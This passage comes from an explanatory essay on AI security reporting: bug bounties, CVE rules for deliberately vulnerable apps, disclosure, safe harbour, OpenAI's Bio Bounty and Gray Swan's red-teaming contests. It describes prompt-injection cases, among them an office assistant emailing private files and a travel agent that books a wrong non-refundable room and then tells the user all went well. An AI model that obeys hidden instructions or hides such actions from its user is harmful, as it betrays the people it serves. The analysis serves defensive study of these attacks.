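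It is unclear from the six awards which explanation is right, because OpenAI hadn't published how many reports it received or why it rejected them. A total of ten reports would suggest that hardly anyone was looking. If there were 600, the likely causes would be poor reports or strict judges, and examples of rejected reports would help distinguish the two. The author asks companies to publish such examples, with enough detail removed to prevent misuse. This seems the most useful of the essay's proposals, and it would cost much less than raising every award.

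The companies' reasons for excluding jailbreaks are strong in some cases and weak in others. Nobody is harmed when a user works hard to make a model swear at them, and OpenAI would gain little by paying for a thousand examples. But Google's point that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session doesn't apply to instructions for a biological weapon, because the victims would be other people. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to recognise this, since both pay for jailbreaks of that kind in programmes with restricted entry. The remaining disagreement is mainly about which other dangers such programmes should cover and who should be allowed to take part.

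The essay also proposes opening these programmes to more people, for example through a test environment where applicants without a track record could show what they can do. This might find talented newcomers, but the applicants would need to be judged, and the essay suggests using a language model for that.

Piao and colleagues looked at 319 public incidents involving companies in their sample, and 41% concerned discrimination, toxic content or misinformation. Only about 5% of the 264 vendors accepted reports of such content problems. News coverage probably exaggerates their share of incidents, because a chatbot's offensive remark makes a better story than a repaired security flaw, and a successful data theft may go unnoticed. The researchers recommend that companies provide a channel for content reports separate from the bug bounty and track the trends, which seems a better way to deal with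 problems that have no single repair.

### Too many reports

Anyone proposing that companies accept more reports has to consider how many they already receive. AI tools can write a convincing vulnerability report in seconds, whether or not the vulnerability exists, and a person still has to check it.

This can leave a product less safe. Suppose a team can check 100 reports a month and receives 100, of which 17 describe real flaws, roughly Google's rate of one in six. The team learns of all 17. Then another 500 automated reports arrive each month, and ten of those are real. The queue now contains 27 real flaws among 600 reports, but a team that checks 100 of them at random will find only four or five, fewer than before even though outsiders reported more.

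Google's open-source bug bounty covers the software it gives away, such as the programming language Go. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, the company said it did so because automated reports had increased sharply and the great majority were invalid. Google has promised news in the first quarter of 2027 but has given no date for a restart.

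Google's pause on open-source bug bounties is narrower than some headlines suggested. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, notes that Google still accepts reports about the supply chain, or how its open-source software is built and distributed. Flaws closely linked to its AI products go to the separate AI programme. But even if the vast majority of the reports were invalid, a few were valid, and researchers who find similar flaws now have to hope that another Google programme will take them.

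GitHub, the code-hosting company, kept its programme open but made it harder to profit from weak reports. In May 2026 it began requiring a working demonstration of each attack, according to daily.dev. Researchers may use AI, but a person must confirm each finding before submitting it. For findings without a significant effect on security, GitHub now sends branded gifts instead of money.

In July it went further. GitHub (2026) divided its programme into a public part and a better-paid part for invited researchers, with these awards:

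| Severity | Public | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public awards are at most half of what they were, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw used to earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more. Researchers who lack a good enough record on HackerOne, the platform that hosts the programme, can submit up to four reports while they build one. To qualify for an invitation, a researcher needs one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings.

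Four reports should be enough for a newcomer who has found something real, and the limit stops anyone from sending hundreds of guesses from one account. The lower awards are harder to defend, because a newcomer who finds a critical flaw saves GitHub from the same damage as an invited researcher would but earns a third as much. GitHub may choose to add a bonus, and the finding would qualify the newcomer for better pay next time, but some researchers may still prefer to look for flaws in another company's product.

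OpenAI is also trying to attract better reports, but by paying more for them. Since November it has multiplied the base award for high-quality reports in its security programme. A reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker could exploit it. The engineers use OpenAI's models to find and reproduce flaws and to test repairs, so they may be able to handle more reports than a team that checks everything by hand.

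Requiring a working demonstration is harder on researchers who study AI products than on those who study ordinary software. An attack that exploits a missing permission check can work every time, so one demonstration is enough. The researcher with the office assistant may send an honest demonstration that fails on the company's first ten attempts, which makes it look much like the invented reports in the same queue. The best protection is to send a complete log of every attempt, including the failures, with the dates, the settings and any model version details the product reveals. The company can then see that an attack that works 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, and it can decide whether the possible harm justifies another 20 attempts.

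## Public disclosure, identifiers and legal protection

In August 2023 somebody obtained CVE identifiers for two SQL injection flaws, one in Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA) and one in Pikachu, a similar training application. The makers had planted both flaws for learners to find. According to the technology news site The Stack, the requests came from an unknown researcher with a days-old GitHub account, who may have been joking or padding out a CV.

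MITRE soon withdrew the identifiers it had issued. The change history in ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2023-39848* (2023) shows that the DVWA record appeared on the evening of 15 August. By the afternoon of 17 August it carried a note that several outsiders disputed it because DVWA exists only for teaching. Five hours later MITRE rejected it as "not a security issue". ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2023-39849* (2023) shows the same dispute and outcome for Pikachu.

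DVWA's developer, Robin Wood, joked about the affair online by apologising to the 731 people whose copies were reachable from the internet and advising them to take these offline until he could write a patch. The security company Positive Technologies appears to have taken him literally. Its *PT-2023-27131 · Unknown · Damn Vulnerable Web Application* (2023) repeats the figure of 731 and recommends removing DVWA from the internet until a patch is available. Anyone relying on this entry could still expect a patch, although nobody will write one. The company last updated the entry in May 2024, nine months after MITRE's withdrawal. By contrast, VulDB's *DVWA 1.0 blind\source\high.php ID sql injection* (2023) has carried a false-positive warning since 18 August 2023.

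### Why a planted flaw gets no identifier

CVE Numbering Authorities are the organisations that issue CVE identifiers. Many of them make software and issue identifiers for their own products. In 2023 they had little guidance on training applications. The older edition of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* had no strict definition of a vulnerability and mostly let the issuer decide what counted as one.

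Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, defines a vulnerability in two parts. The first is a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is a set of conditions that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. DVWA's flaw arguably fits the first part, since an attacker can use it to read the database, but it hardly fits the second, because DVWA's makers invite everybody to exploit it.

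A separate rule prohibits numbering authorities from issuing identifiers for vulnerabilities "deliberately implemented for educational and research purposes", with WebGoat given as an example. The CVE Program had already included this ban in version 4.0 of its rules, which it began to enforce in August 2024. The DVWA case may not have prompted the ban, because work on that version had started in mid-2022, according to the CVE Program's announcement.

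The ban on identifiers depends on why somebody planted the flaw. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a released product also acts deliberately, but an authority may still treat the backdoor as a vulnerability. The ban covers research as well as teaching, so the backdoored models from TrojAI, the US programme for testing backdoor detectors, presumably couldn't get identifiers either.

Authorities also should not issue identifiers for products that were never publicly available, such as an insecure agent that a company builds only for its own staff. *CVE-2023-38707 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, records a rejection under the older version of this rule, where the vulnerable code was in a private repository.

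Without these limits, Kyze-Labs' insecure MCP project alone could add dozens of entries for flaws that nobody needs to patch. Makers who want a CVE-style identifier, perhaps to test a program that reads CVE records, can use the prefix CVE-1900, which the CVE Program reserves for examples and tests.

A test system can still contain a flaw with a genuine identifier. OWASP keeps several outdated libraries in Juice Shop, its insecure online store, so that their known vulnerabilities can serve as challenges. A scanner that reports the identifier of one of these vulnerabilities is correct, because the identifier belongs to the library and applies to every product that contains the vulnerable code.

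### Secrecy for live flaws, isolation for planted ones

Researchers and companies usually handle a flaw in a live product through coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the company privately, the company fixes the flaw, and they agree on a date to publish. OpenAI (2025) describes this process in its CVE assignment policy and aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. While it works on a fix, it keeps the report confidential, except from relevant partners, and asks the researcher not to publicise the details. It often reserves a CVE identifier at this stage, but the identifier stays out of the public list until disclosure.

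If the researcher who found that an office assistant could email private files to strangers published the hidden text on the first day, any attacker could copy it. Customers would then be exposed until the company fixed the flaw. Secrecy would also hurt customers, because they wouldn't know to stop using the assistant in the meantime. A company without a deadline may take longer to fix the flaw, and OpenAI's CVE policy doesn't set a deadline for repairs.

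Version 4.2.0 of the CVE rules limits how far a company can use secrecy to keep a flaw off the public list. A numbering authority normally has the right to decide first whether a flaw in its own product gets an identifier. To keep that right, it must now offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that would prevent publication. A company that accepts reports only through a bug bounty with a permanent secrecy clause could therefore lose the right to decide first.

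Makers of test systems don't have to wait for a fix before disclosing intentional vulnerabilities. Anyone can read the solutions to OWASP Juice Shop, a practice online store, before installing it. The risk falls on the people who run the system, who depend on warnings and isolation. DVWA's *Security policy* warns that attackers will compromise any internet-facing server that runs DVWA. It recommends running the application in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, with network settings that keep it off the open internet. OWASP's standard command for starting Juice Shop in Docker makes it reachable only from the user's own machine.

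The 731 exposed copies of DVWA suggest that many people overlook such warnings, although some may have put their copies online on purpose.

An insecure agent needs more isolation than an insecure website because it can contact other systems on its own. Blocking incoming connections doesn't stop an agent with a mail tool from sending data out. A learner who connects such an agent to a real mailbox puts real data at risk in an exercise meant for synthetic data. It's safer to use accounts that contain nothing of value and to allow only the outgoing connections the exercise needs.

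### Native flaws in test systems

DVWA's makers ask people not to report any flaw in the application. They say it contains both intentional and unintentional vulnerabilities, and that they have left some undocumented for people to discover. About once a year somebody sends a report anyway, and some of these people ask for money because the application lacks standard security headers. The makers would rather people published a blog post or video about what they find.

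This policy saves volunteers a lot of work and suits an application for practice. It's less suitable for a system that people use to score scanners, because outsiders can't tell whether an unlisted flaw is native or planted, and the list never improves.

OWASP, by contrast, encourages Juice Shop users to report unintentional vulnerabilities, which the team either fixes or adds to the challenges. On the *Provide feedback* page of the Juice Shop guide, it asks readers to get in touch if they have found an "accidental vulnerability" that could go on the score board. The team has also run a weekly scan with ZAP, a web security scanner, to look for unintended flaws. ZAP detects only certain kinds of flaw, and somebody still has to separate its new findings from the planted flaws. But when the team adopts an unintended flaw as a challenge, the flaw gets an entry in the catalogue, so later scanners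 can get credit for finding it.

The organisers of a hacking contest can use OWASP's WrongSecrets CTF Party, another deliberately insecure project. OWASP's *Security Policy* for the project directs reports to a Slack channel that anyone can register to use. The volunteers intend to respond within a week but offer no bounty. An open channel is a poor place to describe a flaw that lets a contestant break into the organiser's other computers, though it is fine for flaws that endanger nobody.

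The best way to handle a native flaw therefore depends on whom it could hurt:

| Native flaw | People at risk | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A new route to synthetic data | Nobody | Report it openly; the makers fix it or list it |
| A way out of the test system into the user's computer | Everyone who runs the system | Report it privately; the makers fix it before publishing |
| A flaw in a library that other products use | Users of all those products | Report it privately to the library's makers |
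| A flaw in the project's website or release process | Everyone who downloads the system | Report it privately |

DVWA's makers accept the last kind of report and ask finders not to post it publicly. A flaw of the second kind could also qualify for a CVE identifier, because the ban covers only flaws planted on purpose. For the third kind, the CVE rules advise a numbering authority to make a reasonable effort to notify the library's maker. If the authority uses the library in its own product and the maker is also a numbering authority, the authority using the library must notify the maker and give it the first chance to issue the identifier.

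Praxen found an unlisted weakness in HelperBot, which accepts requests from any website that the user has open. If a learner runs HelperBot with a paid key for a live model, a hostile web page could presumably send it messages at the learner's expense. Anyone who finds this weakness should probably report it to OpenA2A privately, even though the agent's other weaknesses are public.

### How AI flaws fit the CVE system

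Under the current rules, CVE numbering authorities can't refuse an identifier just because a flaw is in an AI system or a cloud service. Under the older rules, if a company ran a service on its own servers, only that company could issue an identifier for a flaw in it, and only when customers or others had to act to resolve the flaw. The CVE list now has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services.

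OpenAI is the numbering authority for its own products. It issues identifiers only for important, exploitable security flaws, and generally doesn't reserve them for flaws on its own servers. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its content policies, and directs researchers to other channels for these problems.

The exclusion of server-side flaws matters for AI products because many people use them as online services. If OpenAI made the office assistant and ran it on its own servers, the leak would normally get no identifier, however serious it was. If customers installed the same assistant on their own computers, the flaw could qualify for one, because OpenAI generally issues identifiers for software it distributes.

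OpenAI's approach is reasonable if the only purpose of an identifier is to prompt customers to install an update, since they can't patch OpenAI's servers. But customers whose files may have leaked have other reasons to want to know about a flaw. Without public records, it is also harder for researchers to learn which flaws occur in hosted AI products and for makers of test systems to imitate them.

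When the CVE Program announced version 4.0 of its rules, it encouraged authorities to issue an identifier for a significantly harmful flaw that might become public, whether or not customers need to act. It also let each authority decide what counts as significant harm, so OpenAI's policy is probably within the rules.

If a flaw is already public, a researcher may still be able to get a CVE identifier for it after OpenAI refuses to issue one. A supervising organisation in the CVE Program must then decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must have another authority issue the identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

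The exclusion of jailbreaks fits the CVE rules better. Under those rules, authorities shouldn't treat a behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. A user who talks a model into giving forbidden advice usually gains no access to anyone's data. The rules also advise against treating a method of bypassing "inherently imperfect" detection as a vulnerability in itself. By that reasoning, a new wording that gets past a prompt injection filter wouldn't normally get an identifier, but a mail tool that lacks a permission check might.

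Under the CVE rules, each flaw that developers can fix independently gets its own identifier, much as it would in a good catalogue. If an authority can't tell whether it has one flaw or two, it should issue a single identifier.

Prompt injection makes vulnerabilities difficult to count when many products share one model. Suppose 50 assistants use the same model and all of them obey hidden text in documents. Under the rules, the number of identifiers depends on whether there is a secure way to use the model. If a permission check is enough to make an assistant secure, each product without one has its own vulnerability, for a total of 50. If no assistant can safely read text from strangers, there is one vulnerability, in the model. Experts could reasonably disagree about which is true, and an authority that isn't sure should issue separate identifiers.

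### One form for many recipients

A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and there is no CVE identifier to help those companies discuss it. The researcher has to find out whom to tell and fill in a different form for each. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allow anonymous reports, and eight coordinate with other organisations after receiving one. Their forms have between 7 and 53 fields. These are some of the systems, along with the common form that the researchers built:

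| System | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, bug bounty | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, via HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
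| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes |

A short form encourages people to report but may leave out what the recipient needs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the researcher reached it (through a website or another company's product, for example) and where the researcher was. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave these details to a free-text box. Only two have a field for whether the flaw is already public, although recipients need to know this to decide what is urgent.

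The FLARE-AI form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question takes the researcher to guidance on the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the form shows only questions relevant to the earlier answers. It covers safety problems as well as security flaws, so researchers can use it to report jailbreaks.

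The researcher can download the finished report or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once. The person who found the office assistant's flaw could notify both the assistant's maker and the developer of its model in one submission. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can sort it automatically.

There is little evidence yet on how well the form works. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had security researchers try early versions with real flaws they had found. These trials helped remove confusing questions, but nobody has measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

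It could also create new problems. An invalid report sent to 20 companies wastes the time of 20 teams, and Google has already had to stop accepting some reports because so many were worthless. Coordinated disclosure could also suffer, because if a researcher sends a report to a public incident database as well as the developer, attackers could read about the flaw before the developer has fixed it. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. Warning researchers which recipients publish the reports they receive would also help.

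### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its products in good faith. Without one, a well-meaning researcher may worry about a lawsuit, because anti-hacking laws can be broad. HackerOne's *Safe harbor FAQ* calls these laws outdated and says that a short, clear promise gives researchers a binding commitment.

In their study of AI vendors, Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the reporting policies that mention AI, but in only 18% of the others. About 54 of the 168 policies they collected had one, or roughly one for every five of the 264 vendors. The policies that mention AI were more complete in nearly every respect, so both features may reflect a company that takes outside reports seriously. Mentioning AI probably isn't what leads a company to offer protection.

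Many of the other policies give researchers vague duties. Of those that don't mention AI, 36% require researchers to comply with the law, but three-quarters of these don't name a specific law. Researchers can't tell from a phrase like "all applicable laws" whether a particular test is allowed.

In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek charges against good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop. It is less clear how this policy applies to people who study a model's harmful or unintended outputs, because such work may not count as security research.

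In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor to address this uncertainty. It offers companies a standard statement that authorises AI testing and protects the people who do it. HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies, so it benefits when more researchers feel safe taking part. The statement is still useful, but researchers have to check that the company they are testing has adopted it. One company's statement also can't bind another company whose service the test happens to reach.

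The protection doesn't cover everything a researcher might do. HackerOne's general safe harbour for security research excludes extortion, for example, and HackerOne advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline.

A promise not to sue may still leave researchers exposed to a more common penalty, losing their accounts. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. A ban takes a company much less effort than a lawsuit, and it can end a project immediately.

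People who test their own copy of a deliberately insecure system seldom need a safe harbour, because the computer is theirs, the data are synthetic, and the makers have invited people to attack the software. This permission doesn't extend to other people's copies. Breaking into one of the 731 exposed DVWA servers without the owner's consent could be as illegal as breaking into any other server. OWASP also asks people not to attack its public demonstration of Juice Shop.

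With an insecure AI system, the learner may own the agent but not the model. When OpenA2A's agents run with a key from OpenAI or Anthropic, every attack text goes to that company's servers, and its usual terms of use apply. The company may see only an account that keeps trying to extract secrets or override instructions, with no sign that the secrets are fake. A learner can avoid this by using the simulated mode or running an open model on their own machine. Anyone who needs a hosted model should first read the provider's rules on security testing, and use a separate account only if those rules allow it.

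## What each practice can show, and programmes that combine them

Suppose a customer asks a travel-booking agent for a cheap hotel in Lisbon, and a web page the agent opens contains hidden instructions to book an expensive, non-refundable room instead. The agent follows them, pays with the customer's card and reports that everything went well. The public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* included mock booking systems, and some of its scenarios put the attacker's text in sidebars or advertisements.

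### One hijacked booking, recorded twice

When developers build a deliberately insecure hotel-booking agent for testing, they write the hostile web page themselves, leave out the step where the customer would confirm a payment, and add a check for whether the agent booked the wrong hotel. In a live product, a researcher finds the same weakness by sending the agent to a page of their own, then reports it to the company.

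| | Catalogue entry | Bounty report |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows of the flaw beforehand | The makers, and anyone who reads the list | Nobody at the company, though an attacker might |
| Who chooses the target | The makers | The researcher, within the company's rules |
| What earns the reward | Passing a check that the makers set in advance | Being the first to report a flaw that the company accepts |
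| Who rates the seriousness | The makers, often by difficulty | The company, by the likely harm to its customers |
| What happens to the flaw | The makers keep it | The company tries to remove it |

The makers can only plant flaws they have thought of. They may have thought of hidden text on a hotel's page but not a guest's review that does the same thing. A researcher who tests the live agent has no list to follow and may try the review.

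The makers of a test system choose the target, so every player faces the same problem and a teacher can compare the results. Bounty researchers tend to look for the flaws that pay the most. If the travel company pays $500 for a way to make a false booking and $20,000 for a way to steal passport details, most of them will look for the second. The company may then receive no reports of false bookings, even if they are easy to cause.

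Players usually get the same points for solving an exercise whether they finish first or tenth, so they lose nothing by helping each other. Bug bounties, however, often pay only the first researcher to report an unintended flaw, which gives researchers a reason to work fast and not share their findings with each other.

One of the two ratings of seriousness can also change without the other. If hotels began to refund every false booking, the company might lower its rating, although the agent would be just as easy to hijack. The exercise would still be worth the same number of points.

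A catalogue keeps its flaws in place, so later scanners can be tested on them too. In a bug bounty, once the company has repaired the live product, outsiders can't repeat the attack and have to rely on the written record, unless somebody rebuilds the flaw as a test.

### What each result supports

Knowing that a scanner finds 90% of the planted flaws in a catalogue helps the travel company choose a scanner, but the company's own agent may contain none of those flaws.

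Twelve valid bounty reports are much better evidence about the agent itself, because they show that it had 12 real flaws. But the company still doesn't know whether the agent had 13 flaws or 200. A change in the number of reports is also hard to interpret. If the company received four valid reports last year and 12 this year, the agent may have become less secure, or the company may have raised its awards.

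Catalogues can become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score about as high as the tests can measure. Such a test can still reveal that a new version has become worse, but it can no longer show which of two strong models is safer. People who look for new attacks may still be able to find a difference.

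### When nobody reports anything

If each of 200 testers independently has a 1% chance of finding the booking flaw, the chance that they all miss it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 20 testers it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so a lack of reports from 20 testers is very weak evidence that the flaw is absent.

The company can combine these figures with its earlier estimate of the chance that such a flaw existed. If that estimate was 50%, the company should lower it to 12% after 200 testers report nothing, but only to 45% after 20 testers report nothing.

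Even the better result concerns a single flaw. If the agent had ten flaws, each with a 13% chance of staying hidden, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one would stay hidden.

Real testers aren't independent. They read the same articles, copy each other's successful methods and often use the same AI tools, so they can all overlook the same thing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that their shared methods can't find the flaw at all, and that otherwise each tester has a 2% chance. Each tester's overall chance is still 1%, but the flaw now stays hidden about half the time:

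| Testers | Chance that the flaw stays hidden | Company's estimate after silence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 200, independent | 13% | 12% |
| 20, independent | 82% | 45% |
| 200, with a shared blind spot | 51% | 34% |

Adding more testers of the same kind would hardly help in the last case, because the chance cannot fall below 50%. The company would do better to find a few people who work differently.

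Testers are not equally active either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced its results. Gray Swan ran the competition behind that paper, and one set of totals in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 4,508 participants, of whom 1,179 (26%) succeeded in at least one attack.

A lack of reports can still be informative when participants differ in skill. Twenty experts who each had a 10% chance of finding a flaw would all miss it about 12% of the time, even if another 180 people signed up and did nothing. But the company may know only that 200 people signed up. If ten of the experts spent the month on another company's product, the chance of a miss would rise to 35%, and the company would still see only 200 sign-ups and no reports.

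Researchers also lose interest in a bounty programme and move on to newer ones, so a second year with few bug reports may mean only that few people are still looking. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) cites an earlier finding that the probability of finding bugs declines in proportion to 1/t⁰·⁴, where t is the time since the programme began. By week 32, the probability would be a quarter of what it was in week one.

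Inviting everybody may not solve the problem. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, model people who each know what a search would cost them and search only if their expected winnings cover it. Every extra rival lowers those winnings, so some people stay away. In one example the prize is 1, a searcher has a 50% chance of success, and costs are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1.25:

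| People invited | Chance that somebody finds the flaw |
|---|---|
| 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 79% |
| No limit | 80% |

The chance levels off because only about three people are expected to search, no matter how many the company invites. In another example, raising the number of people from two to four lowers the chance from 31% to 29%.

The result is very different if some people can search at almost no cost to themselves. When costs start at 0 instead of 0.25, 100 invitations are enough for a 99% chance. A programme may therefore gain more from inviting people who enjoy the work than from inviting more people. The model is simple, since it assumes people either search fully or not at all, but it explains why a company can't judge what a lack of reports means from the number of people who were free to take part.

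### OpenAI's Bio Bounty: a fixed challenge on a real model

OpenAI's Bio Bounty defines success in advance, as a catalogue does, but it looks for native weaknesses rather than planted ones. In the round described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a tester had to write one prompt that would make GPT-5.5 answer five questions on biological safety, starting from a clean chat and without setting off moderation. The first person to succeed on all five would earn $25,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success. The company accepted only vetted testers, limited the test to its Codex Desktop application, and put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

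In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this round into a continuing private programme, beginning with GPT-5.6, and doubled the main award to $50,000. The announcement doesn't mention a winner. OpenAI might have raised the award because nobody had succeeded, or because somebody had and it wanted to attract more people who could, so the increase doesn't show how safe the model is.

Like Anthropic's list of harmful questions, a challenge fixed in advance leaves less to argue about afterwards. OpenAI can also repeat the challenge with successive models. If experienced testers needed a day to defeat one model and a month to defeat the next, that would be useful evidence of progress, provided they hadn't become tired of the task.

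But five questions have to represent a whole field. A prompt that draws out full answers to four of them doesn't earn the main award, although an attacker might need only one answer. Even a prompt that works 80% of the time on each question has only a 33% chance of succeeding on all five in a single run, if the results are independent. OpenAI could also pass its own test without making the model much safer, by training it to refuse those particular questions. It could guard against this with a second set of questions that its safety staff never see.

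Secrecy makes sense here, because a working prompt could help somebody build a weapon. But it also means that when no successes are reported, outsiders can't tell how much that shows, since they don't know whether ten people tried for an hour or 200 tried for a month. OpenAI could publish the number of active testers, the number of attempts and the best partial result without revealing any prompts.

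### Gray Swan's Arena: counting the failures too

Gray Swan tests AI models for several large developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It also runs the Arena, a public website where people compete for money by attacking models. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the redesigned site, which opened on 20 October 2026. The first contest on the redesigned site, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, offered $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November.

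The Arena sets its scenarios in advance and runs them in isolated environments, as a catalogue does, so no real customer loses money. It also pays people to find weaknesses that nobody planted, as a bounty does. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the new contest a bug bounty against "production agent harnesses", meaning the software that surrounds a model in a product. Including this software makes the test more like testing a live travel agent than testing the model alone would be. A person has to operate each agent, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts to misbehave.

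Detailed results are available for an earlier three-week contest in the same series, the one with the mock booking systems. In that contest, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In nearly all of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign of it, as when the travel agent reports that everything went well.

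The Arena's main advantage over a bounty is that it records failed attempts. A company that receives three bounty reports can't tell whether researchers tried 30 or 30,000 times, but the contest provides a success rate for attacks on each model. It also hid the models' names so that participants couldn't concentrate on a company they disliked.

A low success rate per attempt can still be a serious risk. According to Gray Swan, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most robust of 24 models in a contest in late November 2026, and 11.4% succeeded against the weakest. At 0.3%, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 231 independent attempts, which software can make in an afternoon.

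The contest's rates don't predict how often real agents are hijacked. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. An attacker who plants text on a real hotel's page has to guess what the customer will ask and how the booking tool works. But participants couldn't adapt their attack over several turns of one conversation, which a real attacker might be able to do.

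The number of successes also doesn't measure the number of flaws, because the organisers removed only identical attacks, so changing one word was enough to create a new one. The prize money came to less than $5 per success, which would be very cheap if each success were a separate flaw. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts. This could mean that participants had many more methods to find, or that they kept rewording the ones they had.

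Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment that shows why the difference matters. Researchers used two automatic attack tools on the same small model. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the model to resist each collection. They then tried three new kinds of attack on both copies. At its worst, the copy trained on the larger collection fell for attacks in 19 of 40 tasks, while the other did so in 11. The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups.

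The researchers think that each tool kept reusing a trick once it had worked, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. The test covered only forty tasks, and the researchers chose ones that were known to be vulnerable. Still, the result gives contest organisers, like the makers of catalogues, a good reason to count distinct methods too.

The organisers turned some of the contest's successful attacks into a reusable test. They chose up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679. They published the software for running the test but kept most of the attacks private. The 95 they released had worked on Qwen, an open model, but not on any closed model.

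Attacks that beat robust models are especially useful in such a collection. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, reports that these attacks were particularly likely to work on weaker models too, but not the other way round. A model that resists attacks collected from weak models may therefore still be easy to hijack.

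Repeating the contest with new scenarios keeps the test from becoming outdated but makes results harder to compare over time. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the best models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The top performer in the original Arena was a lawyer. If success rates fall over the next year, the models may have improved, or the best attackers may have left. Gray Swan could distinguish between these explanations by including the same older model in every contest. If attackers also did worse against that model, at least part of the fall would be due to the attackers or the scenarios.

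### A planted bug that pays people to look

The Bio Bounty and the Arena contain no planted flaws. In *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023) suggest adding a planted bug to a bounty, so that people who come for it may also find a bug that was already there. To limit the cost, it may be best to plant the bug only some of the time, they write.

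*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* models a company that divides a fixed prize budget between native bugs and planted ones. Each researcher decides whether to search by comparing the expected winnings with their own cost. Anyone who searches has some chance of finding each bug, and if several people find the same one, one of them, chosen at random, gets the prize.

Researchers who search for a native bug may find nothing, because the bug may not exist. A planted bug does exist, and the company can make it easy to find, so a dollar offered for it attracts more searchers than a dollar offered for a native bug. Gersbach and colleagues prove that one planted bug is enough, because adding more would move prize money from the easiest bug to others that attract fewer searchers.

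In their worked example there are two researchers, whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. There is a 50% chance that a native bug exists, and each searcher has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. Finding it is worth 2 to the company, which has a prize budget of 0.5. The middle row follows from the paper's formula:

| | No planted bug | One planted bug |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost at which a researcher still searches | 0.12 | 0.22 |
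| Chance of finding the native bug, if it exists | 12% | 21% |
| Company's expected gain after paying prizes | 0.088 | 0.111 |

The paper suggests prizes of 4/14 for the native bug and 3/14 for the planted one, but these attract slightly more searching than is best for the company. Prizes of about 0.34 and 0.16 would produce the figures in the table, according to the paper's own equations.

The planted bug helps only a company with a limited budget. A company with a budget of 16/17 (about 0.94) or more could attract as much searching by offering a larger prize for the native bug alone. It would pay the same on average, since it would often pay nothing, but it would need nearly twice as much money ready.

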